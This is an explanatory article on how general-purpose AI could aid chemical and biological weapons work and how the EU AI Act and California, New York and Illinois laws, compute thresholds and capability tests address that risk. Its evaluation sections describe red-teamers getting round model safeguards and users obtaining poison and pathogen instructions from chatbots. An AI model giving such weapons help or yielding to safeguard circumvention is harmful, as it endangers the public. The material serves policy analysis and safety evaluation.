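# Regulating the chemical, biological and genetic-sequence misuse risks of general-purpose AI models

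## How AI models could contribute to chemical and biological weapons, and what older law covers

General-purpose AI models can do many different kinds of task. The best known are the large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which learn from enormous collections of text and can explain, summarise, plan and write computer code. Their abilities extend to chemistry and biology, and for some years legislators, security services and the developers themselves have feared that this will help somebody make a weapon. The resulting rules are a patchwork of parts of the European Union's AI Act, state laws in California and New York, the developers' own safety policies, and controls on the sale of synthetic DNA. Legal texts usually group these weapons under the label CBRN, which stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.

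A chemical weapon injures people with a toxic substance, often within minutes. A biological weapon causes disease, which takes hours to weeks to appear and, if contagious, can spread far beyond the people first exposed. The treaties on chemical and biological weapons both cover toxins, the poisons that living organisms make. Contagion is why most of the argument about AI concerns biology. In *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, Sandbrink (2023) wrote that AI could make chemical weapons easier to obtain, citing an experiment in which a drug-discovery tool generated plausible new toxic compounds. But he thought the added harm would be limited because a chemical does not pass from one victim to the next.

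Almost all the knowledge at issue is dual use, meaning it has both legitimate and harmful uses. Virologists study how bird flu adapts to mammals because they want warning of the next pandemic, but the same findings could help someone trying to start one. If a regulator orders developers to remove such a subject from their models, vaccine researchers can't use the models to study it either.

### Chatbots, biological models and agents

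A general-purpose model mostly produces language, such as explanations, plans and advice on why an experiment went wrong. A biological model learns mainly from genetic or protein data and predicts or designs sequences and structures. Evo 2, which the Arc Institute, Stanford University and Nvidia announced in 2025, learned from about 9 trillion nucleotides, the letters of the genetic code, and can propose new sequences. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the three-dimensional shape of proteins. Neither is a chatbot, and users need training to frame a biological problem and judge whether the output makes sense.

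An agent is a system, usually built around a general-purpose model, that pursues a goal over many steps and uses tools. It may search databases, run code, call on other models or send instructions to laboratory robots. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) describes science agents that already review literature and run scientific workflows on their own. Agents make the difficulty of using biological models less reassuring, because a person who could not operate such a model may be able to ask an agent to do it.

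The developers differ as well. A few wealthy companies build the leading general-purpose models and mostly sell access to them. Universities and companies of all sizes build biological models, and they often publish them as open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run or alter. (Open-weight chatbots exist too.)

### From intent to harm

Attacking people with a chemical or biological weapon involves, very roughly, four stages: planning, obtaining materials, production and release. Failure at any stage can end the attempt.

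Planning depends almost entirely on information, so a general-purpose model can help most at this stage. The older objection that a search engine could find anything a chatbot might say is largely true for published facts, but it understates how convenient a chatbot is. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, Jasper Götting of SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, said that typing a question and getting the information already assembled is starkly different from hunting for the pieces oneself and probably failing.

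Besides information, an attacker needs equipment and a pathogen or toxic chemical. A model can advise on buying these, but a supplier still has to provide them, which is why governments also regulate sellers of synthetic DNA and precursor chemicals. In War on the Rocks' *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, a researcher in AI-assisted bioengineering argues that AI tools already outperform experts at some design tasks but will not enable anyone to manufacture a virus without vital parts of the biology supply chain.

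Weapons production depends heavily on tacit knowledge, practical laboratory skill that people learn by doing and that is hard to write down. Sandbrink counts everything from the details of a particular set-up to motor memory as tacit knowledge. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* gives the example of working out why a delicate experiment failed, which a textbook alone does not teach. Models offer troubleshooting advice, but in the first randomised trial of novices in a working laboratory, chatbots brought no significant improvement over the internet alone. SecureBio and RAND, an American research institute, then read the transcripts and found that the models had often given incorrect advice, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*. The novices' difficulties may therefore have come partly from bad advice rather than a lack of tacit knowledge, and newer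 models may give better advice.

Release again poses physical problems that are hard to rehearse in secret. But Sandbrink lists delivery among the areas where missing knowledge has been a bottleneck, so information also matters at this stage, though less than in planning.

People in this field often debate the case of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult that tried several times in the 1990s to develop and use biological weapons, and failed. The cult had fewer than two dozen technical people and a budget in the millions of dollars, according to *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). It had more success with chemical weapons. In 1995 its members released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway, killing more than a dozen people and injuring many more.

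Sceptics conclude that if a rich cult with trained scientists could not make a biological weapon, hardly any terrorist could. Овчинский (2026), in *ИИ и биотерроризм*, relays the opposite reading from an article in the magazine War on the Rocks, which holds that the cult's experts may not have had the particular expertise the task required, and that its secrecy and internal structure kept the knowledge it did have from informing decisions. Sandbrink tends to agree. The lead researcher held a doctorate in virology, but Sandbrink thinks he misunderstood some basic matters and lacked the hands-on skill for others. A chatbot could plausibly have corrected the misunderstandings. It is much less certain that written advice could have supplied the skill, and Sandbrink leaves that question open.

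The anthrax letters of 2001 are almost the reverse case. Someone posted anthrax spores to American news organisations and senators, killing five people and making seventeen others ill. The clean-up cost billions of dollars. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, an anthrax specialist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory, who died in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him. A National Academies panel later judged that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from. If the FBI was right, the attacker already had the material, the equipment and long experience with both, so a chatbot would have added little.

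### Novices and experts

A model's contribution is usually called uplift, which is how much better a person does a task with the model than with the resources they would otherwise have. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues define it relative to the individual, so it may mean turning a beginner into a fluent practitioner or giving a trained researcher a technique they couldn't use before. These two kinds of uplift call for different precautions.

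Sandbrink frames the distinction as lowering barriers versus raising the ceiling of harm. General-purpose models would mostly lower barriers, by bringing existing knowledge within reach of more people. Biological models would raise the ceiling, since they might eventually let sophisticated teams design pathogens worse than any found in nature. The claim about biological models is still a forecast.

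The earlier division between chatbots that help novices and biological models that help experts has become less clear, because a single general-purpose model may now help both groups. In June 2026 Anthropic, the developer of Claude, classed its Mythos 5 model as able to give significant help to people with basic technical backgrounds. It also thought the model could probably speed up expert teams working on novel biological weapons, but judged that it fell short of the company's formal threshold for that risk.

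Opinions differ on who gains most from AI. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues argue that access to information is not the constraint for states. They ask instead whether AI-assisted design could make biological weapons easier to control, aim and disown, which would weaken the reasons most governments have had for not pursuing them. They also cite the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, whose experts expect the largest near-term uplift among "somewhat capable groups" with some scientific background. Filippa Lentzos of King's College London told The Guardian that AI amplifies existing expertise in a well-equipped laboratory, according to Digi24's *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase*. The Stanford synthetic biologist Drew Endy calls the net effect of chatbots on present risk relatively limited, according to Enikos.gr's *New York Times*.

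The disagreement matters for choosing safeguards. Refusals and identity checks may stop a beginner, but an expert at a research institute can present every question as ordinary science, and most questions from such experts are ordinary science.

A biological attack requires the will to use such a weapon as well as the ability. Olvera interviewed experienced laboratory practitioners for *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, and they stressed that biological weapons are hard to time and aim. Most people who want to do harm therefore choose a bomb or a gun, and AI also makes those attacks easier to plan.

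### The record so far

As of late 2026, nobody had publicly documented an attack with a chemical or biological weapon that an AI model made possible. Transformer stated earlier that year that AI-enabled biological attacks had not happened. In October, Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* reported no public evidence that an AI agent had started a weapons project or deployed a pathogen by itself. The New Republic's *How AI Chatbots Are Supercharging Digital Radicalization* cites at least five cases in which lone extremists consulted chatbots before attacks, but none of these attacks is described as chemical or biological.

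The nearest case comes from India, where in 2025 police investigated a doctor and others over an alleged plot to make the toxin ricin. The suspects had allegedly used chatbots and AI search tools, but Digi24 reports that it is unclear whether the answers contributed anything.

Suspicious requests are much better documented. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including five biological cases. In one, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research*, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning work on highly pathogenic bird flu. Anthropic called the research clearly dual use and estimated that the uplift was limited. Another case involved a grant application that presented its researchers as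 civilians, although Anthropic linked the work to a military research institute. Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed the report before publication, called the findings "chilling", according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. The cases are worrying, but Anthropic selected them as its most notable, and they show research and requests for help rather than a finished weapon.

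### The law before AI

The law against these weapons is much older than AI models, but its central ban has held up well. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and entered into force in 1975, commits its members never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological agents or toxins of types and in quantities that have no justification for peaceful purposes. The convention has no inspectorate. Fakti.bg's *Новата опасност* puts its membership at 189 states and lists Egypt, Syria and Israel among the non-members.

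The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is overseen by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague, which inspects declared sites and monitors three lists of chemicals. The convention's ban extends beyond those lists. Under its general purpose criterion, every toxic chemical and every precursor of one counts as a chemical weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose and held in types and quantities that fit that purpose. Chlorine, for example, is on none of the lists and is lawful at a waterworks, but it is a chemical weapon when used in a bomb. The Biological Weapons Convention's wording has the same effect, so both treaties already cover substances that nobody has invented yet, including any that an AI model might design.

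Treaties bind governments, which must then apply the rules to everyone else through national law. US statutes make it a crime to develop, acquire or possess a biological agent for use as a weapon, or to make or possess a chemical weapon. They also punish attempts and conspiracies. One federal provision deals directly with information by prohibiting people from teaching others how to make a weapon of mass destruction, but it applies only if the teacher intends the information to be used for a violent federal crime or knows that the student plans to use it for one.

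Controls on listed pathogens apply before anyone has formed a bad intention. Laboratories in the United States that hold "select agents" must register with the government, and people who handle the agents must pass a security check. Congress tightened these rules after the anthrax letters. Export controls apply the same approach to cross-border transfers of pathogens, chemicals, equipment and technical information. The Australia Group, an informal association of exporting countries, agrees on common control lists, which its members write into national law.

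The lists are the outdated part of the older law. CSIS counts 63 select agents, and about 150 distinct items once American export controls are added. It warns that a biological model might one day produce a dangerous organism that is on neither list, though it acknowledges that this is well beyond what current systems can do.

### Where general knowledge falls outside

A chatbot's answer is neither a pathogen nor a precursor, so the lists do not cover it. Export rules can cover technical information, but American regulations exempt what is already published, and general-purpose models are trained largely on published material. Both conventions forbid their members to assist anyone in making these weapons, and criminal law punishes accomplices, but a helper's guilt generally depends on what the helper intended or knew. A company that offers an assistant to millions of people does not intend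 to help anyone make a weapon, and it usually does not know what the user wants in any one conversation. Even when a user states an intention to kill, an automated filter may be the only thing that has processed the message, and it is far from clear whether the company then "knows" anything in the legal sense. The user remains liable for making or attempting to make a weapon, but by then the user has already used the advice.

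Mediafax's *WSJ*, a Romanian summary of Wall Street Journal reporting from 2026, describes people who asked ChatGPT about poisons and pathogens and in some cases received instructions. OpenAI banned the accounts but did not alert the authorities, and no US federal rule required companies to restrict such questions or report them. The same summary adds that the Commerce Department restricted foreign use of two Anthropic models, but such a restriction governs who may use a product, not what information it may provide.

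This gap mattered less before chatbots, because published knowledge gave most people only part of what they needed to make a chemical or biological weapon. To learn the rest, they usually had to find an expert, who could ask why they wanted to know.

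## Which models and which harms the laws cover

The newer AI laws put duties on developers before anyone has misused a model. Each law's reach depends on which models it covers and how it defines harm. The definition determines the dangers that developers of covered models must assess and manage. A model that could help someone make a weapon may fall outside a law because it is too small or because the help it gives does not meet the law's definition of harm.

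Four laws matter most here: the European Union's AI Act, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. As of October 2026 only the European and Californian rules apply. The other two take effect on 1 January 2027.

### Systemic risk in the EU AI Act

The AI Act reserves its heaviest duties on general-purpose models for those "with systemic risk". According to the text reproduced in SpringLex's *Article 51*, a systemic risk is specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale through the companies and products that rely on the models. The impact may come from the models' reach, or from actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

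This definition contains no casualty figure and does not mention weapons. The Act's general definition of risk, in the European Commission's *Article 3*, combines the probability of a harm with its severity, so a very unlikely attack can still count if it would be severe enough. The Act restricts "high-impact capabilities" to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models, so the standard rises whenever somebody releases a better one.

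Weapons appear in the recitals, the numbered paragraphs at the front of an EU law that explain its purpose. Courts use recitals to interpret the articles, but a recital alone cannot create a duty. The European Commission's *Recital 110* lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks among those that international approaches have identified, "such as the ways in which barriers to entry can be lowered". It mentions the development, design, acquisition and use of weapons. It also covers cyberattacks, models that copy themselves, discrimination and disinformation.

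The recital also lists factors that affect the level of risk, including a model's access to tools, how its developer releases it and whether its guardrails can be removed. A provider assessing weapons risk therefore has reason to consider what an agent built on the model could do and what someone could do with a downloaded copy, as well as what the chatbot says in ordinary use.

### Catastrophic risk in California, New York and Illinois

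California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He signed its successor, SB 53, on 29 September 2025. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes SB 53 as the first frontier AI safety legislation in the United States.

SB 53 is much more specific than the European definition. In the text that AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model, or its storage, use or deployment of one, will materially contribute to one of two outcomes:

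- deaths or serious injuries among more than 50 people; or
- property damage or losses above $1 billion.

The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model gives "expert-level assistance in the creation or release" of a CBRN weapon, commits a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes the control of its developer or user.

If a frontier model had given expert-level help with the 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway, the deaths and serious injuries would very probably have passed the threshold of 50. The 2001 anthrax letters are harder to classify. Their 22 casualties fall well short of 50, but the FBI put the total damage at more than $1 billion. A court would have to decide how much of that was damage to property, and whether letters posted on two dates three weeks apart are a single incident. The definition covers the risk of such an attack,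 so it can apply before one happens, and a developer must judge that risk while it still controls the model.

The statute does not define "expert-level". The phrase might mean advice as good as an expert would give, or advice good enough to be useful to an expert. A beginner mostly needs patient explanation and the correction of ordinary mistakes, which a competent graduate student could provide. On a strict reading, such help is not expert-level, even though it might be what makes an attempt succeed. The scope of "creation or release" is also partly unclear. It plainly includes help with production and dispersal, and probably includes help with buying equipment as part of creation, but it may not include help with choosing a target.

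New York reached the same definition after revising its RAISE Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with the legislature that it would revise the text, and she signed the revisions on 27 March 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The revising statute, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repeals and replaces the entire earlier article. Many summaries still describe the repealed version.

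The New York State Senate's superseded text counted harm done by another person against a developer only if the developer's activities had made the harm "substantially easier or more likely". The new version drops this rule and uses California's phrase, "materially contribute", without defining it. The old wording directed attention to what the model had added to the attacker's chances, though a developer could reasonably argue that the two phrases amount to the same thing.

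Illinois became the third state with a frontier AI safety law, after California and New York, when Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the law's definition of catastrophic risk "virtually identical" to those in the other two states. The wording on weapons in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* is identical to that in the California and New York laws.

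The three states also share three exceptions. They exclude lawful activity of the federal government, so a national laboratory's biodefence work does not count. They exclude harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to it. And they exclude a model's output if the same information is already "publicly accessible in a substantially similar form" elsewhere, not counting what other foundation models produce.

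The public-information exception is meant to limit the law to marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what existing sources allow. The EU definition has no such exception.

### Training compute as the test of coverage

All four laws decide coverage mainly by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation. For a language model, engineers estimate the total with a simple approximation:

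training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the short pieces of text it learns from. The factor of six is the approximate number of operations per parameter that training requires for each token. Making a prediction takes roughly two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to correct the parameters takes about four more.

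Take a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

The EU threshold is 10^25 floating-point operations of training compute, and the American one is 10^26. Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model that Meta released in 2024, took about 3.6 times the EU threshold to train, but only about 36 per cent of the American one. A developer would need to train a model of about that size on nearly 42 trillion tokens to reach 10^26.

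The formula counts only the parameters used for each token, and many recent models use only a fraction of their total at a time. A model with a trillion parameters that activates 40 billion per token would need 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP to train on the same 15 trillion tokens. It would fall below both thresholds despite having more than twice as many parameters as the first model.

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations has high-impact capabilities and therefore systemic risk (European Commission, *Article 51*). Providers may contest the presumption by showing that their model's actual capabilities do not present such a risk (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*, 2025). A very large model with mediocre capabilities could in principle avoid the classification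 this way.

The Commission can also extend the rules to a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models with high-impact capabilities. It can designate such a model on its own initiative or after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. The criteria in Prighter's *Annex XIII* include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the data set, the training compute, and the kinds of input and output. The European Commission's published answers on general-purpose models add capability evaluations, the number of users, scalability and access to tools.

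The Commission's power to designate models only partly solves the problem of small but dangerous ones, because the Commission would have to find that a model was equivalent to the most advanced models. A model that matched them only in chemistry might not qualify.

The American laws set a fixed threshold, defining a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, regardless of what it can do. The threshold is not a rebuttable presumption, and no official can designate a smaller model. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* traces the figure to Executive Order 14110, President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. That order also set a much lower threshold, 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, but the states did not copy it.

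The states then divide developers by revenue. A "large frontier developer" is one whose gross revenue, including that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Large frontier developers have heavier duties, such as publishing a safety framework. Smaller ones must still publish basic information and report serious incidents. Counting affiliates prevents a large technology company from avoiding the heavier duties by placing its models in a subsidiary with no sales. But a heavily funded start-up could train one of the world's most capable models and stay in the lighter category until the year after its revenue passed $500 million. The AI Act's test for systemic risk has no revenue condition.

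New York's law applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. It exempts academic AI research at the state's accredited colleges and universities, along with Empire AI, a research computing consortium.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended in 2026 | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name of the harm | Systemic risk | Catastrophic risk | Catastrophic risk | Catastrophic risk |
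| Minimum scale | Significant impact on the EU market; no figures | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident | Same as California | Same as California |
| Weapons wording | CBRN risks, including lower barriers to entry (in a recital) | Expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon | Same as California | Same as California |
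| Exception for public information | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Compute line | More than 10^25 FLOP, as a presumption the provider can contest | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
| Models below the line | The Commission can designate them | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Revenue test | None | More than $500 million for the heavier duties | More than $500 million for the heavier duties | More than $500 million for the heavier duties |
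| Date of effect | 2 August 2025 for the general-purpose model rules | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 |

The European date comes from DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*. The EU amended other parts of the AI Act in July 2026 but did not change Article 51.

### What compute misses

Developers now do substantial training after the original long run, for instance by rewarding a model for correct solutions to hard problems. Each state counts the original run together with any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. If the developer of the 400-billion-parameter model spent another 7 × 10^25 FLOP on reinforcement learning, the total would reach 1.06 × 10^26 and the model would become a frontier model. The European Commission's *Recital 111* likewise counts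 work that enhances a model's capabilities before deployment, including fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data.

The laws are weaker on later training by somebody else. California and New York define a frontier developer as a person who has used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations to train the model. The drafting is not perfectly clear, but a company that downloads another firm's model and modifies it with little compute does not seem to fit this definition. The European Commission's (2025) guidelines treat a company that modifies another firm's model as a provider in its own right if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. For the example model, that threshold would be 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Removing a model's safeguards, or training it further in one branch of science, can take a tiny fraction of that amount. The original developer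 may still have duties, but the person who made the model more dangerous would have none under these provisions.

Distillation raises a similar problem. A developer trains a small model on the answers of a larger one, which gives it much of the larger model's ability at a fraction of the cost. New York's 2025 text defined distillation, but the amended law does not mention it, and neither do California's and Illinois's laws. A distilled model might perform nearly as well as a frontier model even though it used far fewer than 10^26 operations. In Europe, the compute used to generate the larger model's answers can count as synthetic data generation. According to Technology's Legal Edge, the Commission's guidelines also keep smaller variants within the Act as general-purpose models, but do not automatically classify them as models with systemic risk.

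The laws do not count compute used after training. A "reasoning" model can work on a question for minutes or hours, try several approaches and check its results, and its answers often improve the longer it works. An agent can also use database searches and specialised software. If one company offered a trained model that answered instantly, and another offered the same model with far more compute for reasoning and a set of scientific tools, the laws would assign both versions the same compute figure. The European Commission could consider tool access when deciding whether to designate a model, but the American thresholds do not allow for it.

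Small specialised models also fall outside these laws because of how the laws define the models they cover. The three states' laws cover only a "foundation model", which must be trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output, and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. The AI Act similarly requires "significant generality". A model trained only on genetic sequences would probably fail these tests however much compute its developer used. To cover most biological models, legislators would therefore have to change the definition or write separate rules, because lowering the compute threshold would not be enough.

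The proxy can also cover models that pose little biological risk. A developer might remove dangerous biology from the training data and produce a very large model that is of little use to a weapon-maker but still exceeds the threshold. In Europe, its provider could contest the presumption but would have to address every other systemic risk as well. In the American states, the developer would still be covered and would report a low risk.

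A deeper difficulty is that the most advanced models and the dangerous models are different groups. The European Commission's answers describe the threshold as a way to single out the most advanced models as the technology improves. If that is the aim, the threshold should rise as frontier models use more compute. But the compute needed for any given ability tends to fall as training methods improve, which is a reason to lower the threshold if the aim is to catch models that can help make a weapon. Recital 111 mentions algorithmic improvements and better hardware as reasons to adjust the threshold but doesn't settle which aim should prevail.

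The second aim seems the right one for weapons risk, because a model that can guide a beginner through dangerous work does not become safer when a competitor releases a better one. California's legislature conceded much of this in its findings. It acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and suggested that additional legislation might then be necessary.

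### Why legislators use compute anyway

The best argument for a compute threshold is that a developer can calculate training compute from the planned model size and amount of data, and so know before training begins whether the law will apply. A threshold based on dangerous capability couldn't be applied until the model had been trained and tested, and by then the developer might already be using it internally.

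SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year, with the first review due by 1 January 2027, and recommend changes to the legislature. The department must consider whether developers can determine their status before training or deployment, how easily they can do so, and whether outsiders can verify it. Compute does well on the first two criteria. It does adequately on the third, because a large training run needs many chips and a lot of electricity, although outsiders usually have to estimate the total compute.

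Training compute is also a rough indicator of capability. Among models built with similar methods at about the same time, those trained with more compute are generally better at a wide range of tasks, including scientific ones. Compute becomes a less reliable indicator as developers find other ways to improve their models, but it is still more informative than a company's description of its product.

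Finally, a high threshold limits the number of companies involved. SB 53 aims to track the most advanced systems without burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, according to its findings. New York's original law applied the 10^26 threshold and also required that training had cost more than $100 million in compute, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Few organisations spend that much on a single model, and those that do can afford to employ people to assess it.

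These are good reasons to use compute to decide who must investigate a model, but not to treat a model below the threshold as safe. The statutes do not declare such models safe, but they do not require anyone to find out whether they are. The European Commission can correct a bad outcome for an individual model by designating it, whereas a state has to amend its statute. New York's regulator does not have to report on possible changes to the law until 2028, and Illinois's regulator has until 2029.

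### A clear summary of published material

Suppose a user asks a general-purpose model to explain how a dangerous pathogen spreads and why past attempts to use it as a weapon failed. All the relevant information is in print, but it is scattered across textbooks, journal articles and government histories. The model combines this information, without adding new facts, into two well-organised pages that a person without a biology degree can follow.

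If this is the 400-billion-parameter model, trained with 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, the three American laws do not apply, so the exception for public information is not relevant. The AI Act presumes that the model poses systemic risk, so the European provider has to consider whether answers of this kind contribute to that risk.

Now suppose that the developer used 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train the model, enough to bring it under all four laws. These laws require the developer to assess risks, but none makes the answer itself an offence. The legal question is therefore whether the risk assessment must cover this sort of answer.

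In the American states, whether the exception applies depends largely on what "information" means. If it means the individual facts, the exception applies, because each fact is publicly accessible. If it means the two pages as a whole, the developer would need to find a public source in a "substantially similar form". An encyclopaedia article covering the same material would probably qualify, but forty papers that nobody had brought together probably would not, since the exception refers to the form of the information as well as its content.

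The narrower reading of the exception better fits both its wording and the reason for concern, which is largely the convenience of having published material already assembled. A developer would no doubt prefer the broader reading, under which almost any synthesis of published work would not count. As far as is publicly known, no court has yet had to choose between the two.

It is also unclear whether an article behind an expensive paywall, or a report that exists only in one archive, is "publicly accessible". The source cannot be a foundation model, so a developer cannot excuse its chatbot by showing that a rival's gives the same information. But the statutes do not explain how to treat the many web pages that people have produced with chatbots.

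Even if the exception does not apply, the summary may not count as a catastrophic risk. It would have to amount to expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a weapon, and carry a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to harm on the required scale. A readable history of failed weapons programmes would probably meet neither condition.

The European analysis has no exclusion for published material. A clear summary can lower a barrier to entry even when every sentence in it has a public source, so the provider cannot disregard the model's answer just by citing those sources. The provider can still argue that systemic risk has to be specific to high-impact capabilities, and that the risk is hardly specific to the most advanced models if much older and weaker ones could write the same summary. It may therefore reach the same conclusion as its American counterpart, but it has to compare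 its model with other models as well as with published material.

The position changes if the user returns to describe a failed experiment and the model works out why it failed. The general principles may all be published, but a diagnosis of that particular failure is unlikely to exist anywhere in a substantially similar form. The American exception would then do little to protect the developer, and the remaining question would be whether the diagnosis was expert-level assistance with a weapon.

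## How dangerous capability is measured

Training compute determines which developers must assess their models, but only testing can show whether a particular model could help someone make a weapon. In the simplest tests, the model answers written questions. In more realistic ones, experts try to get dangerous help from the model, or researchers compare people who use it with people who don't on tasks done at a computer or in a laboratory.

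All these tests measure ability or uplift. The risk of an attack also depends on how many people want to carry one out and whether they can obtain the materials, which no test of a model can determine.

### Question benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a marking scheme. The best known in this field is the Virology Capabilities Test, which SecureBio and other researchers published in 2025. Its questions cover practical laboratory problems, such as why an experiment failed, and require knowledge that virologists mostly learn on the job. Each question includes several statements, and the model must select all the true ones and no false ones.

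A question with four statements has 2^4 = 16 possible answers, and one with ten has 1,024, so guesses are rarely right and even good scores look low. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that expert virologists averaged about 22 per cent. They had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could use any resource except AI models and colleagues. METR (2026), an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, reports that OpenAI's o3, a model from April 2025, did better than 94 per cent of virologists on questions in their own specialties.

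Once a benchmark exists, anyone with access to it can quickly run it on a new model and compare the score with earlier ones. Building one can be expensive, however. METR estimates that the Virology Capabilities Test cost about $0.4 million and that LAB-Bench, a benchmark of biology research tasks, cost $2.9 million. By comparison, the largest laboratory trial so far cost $1.9 million.

If a model scored worse than experts on a benchmark, its developer used to have some reason to think it would be little help with the real work. METR notes that models now beat experts on most of these benchmarks, so developers have lost this way of ruling out risk. But a high score doesn't establish that a model is dangerous. Experts write the benchmark questions, picking out the relevant details and using the right technical terms. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance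 on Novice Performance in Biology* that a beginner with a failed experiment has to do all that alone and then recognise a wrong answer.

Safeguards can lower a model's benchmark scores, because developers train models to refuse risky questions and benchmarks often count a refusal as a wrong answer. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* presents an index that combines a model's results on several benchmarks into one number. The index has clearly risen over successive generations of models, yet some newer models score below older ones from the same family because they refuse more. A user who got past the refusals would still have the more capable model. Evaluators who want to measure capability therefore need a version without safeguards, which only the developer can supply unless the model is open-weight.

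Benchmark questions can also leak into training data. Some participants in Zhang and colleagues' study found the full text of questions from two public benchmarks online, where a developer could have collected them too. Keeping questions private reduces this problem but makes them harder for outsiders to check.

Newer benchmarks test how well an agent can use biological software. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, RAND, 2026) found that agents could manage initial interactions with such tools, which could lower the expertise a user needs. *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)* (2026) tested models on tasks using protein design software. The models could identify which measures to use to judge a structure's stability, but they often failed to operate the tools and did worse when a task combined biological theory with tool use. Four models,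 including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, frequently stopped early, but all four date from 2025, so this finding was probably out of date when the paper appeared in September 2026.

### Expert red-teaming

Red-teamers act as attackers and look for dangerous help that a fixed list of questions would miss. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) describes how biosecurity specialists usually do this. They hold long conversations with a model about weapons and set it tasks with many steps. They test whether it can devise something new by having it work on harmless organisms. They also record how easily they can get round its safeguards.

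A red team can show that a model can give a particular kind of help. It provides much weaker evidence of how much difference that help would make, because the testers already have expertise that an attacker may lack, and usually nobody attempts the same task without the model for comparison. If the team finds nothing, the model may be harmless, or the team may have run out of time or ideas.

In 2024 RAND published a red-team study with a comparison group. Small teams played the role of malicious groups and spent up to 80 hours per person, over seven weeks, planning a large-scale biological attack. Some teams had only the internet, while others also had a language model. Experts scored the finished plans and found no significant difference between the two groups. The study is now mainly of historical interest because it used models from 2023. It also had few teams and did not test the plans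 in practice.

### Uplift trials at a computer

An uplift trial gives some people a model and others only the internet, and compares how well they do. OpenAI ran an early one with 100 participants, half of them biologists with doctorates and half students, and published the results in January 2024. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher than experts without it, and students with it scored 0.25 points higher than students without it, but neither difference was statistically significant.

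Zhang and colleagues found a much larger effect with models from 2025. They gave 57 biology novices tasks from eight benchmarks. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered written questions over two months, alternating between having models and only the internet. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, and each typically did one longer task under a single condition. Participants with model access could use several leading models together, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from halfway through, Claude Opus 4.

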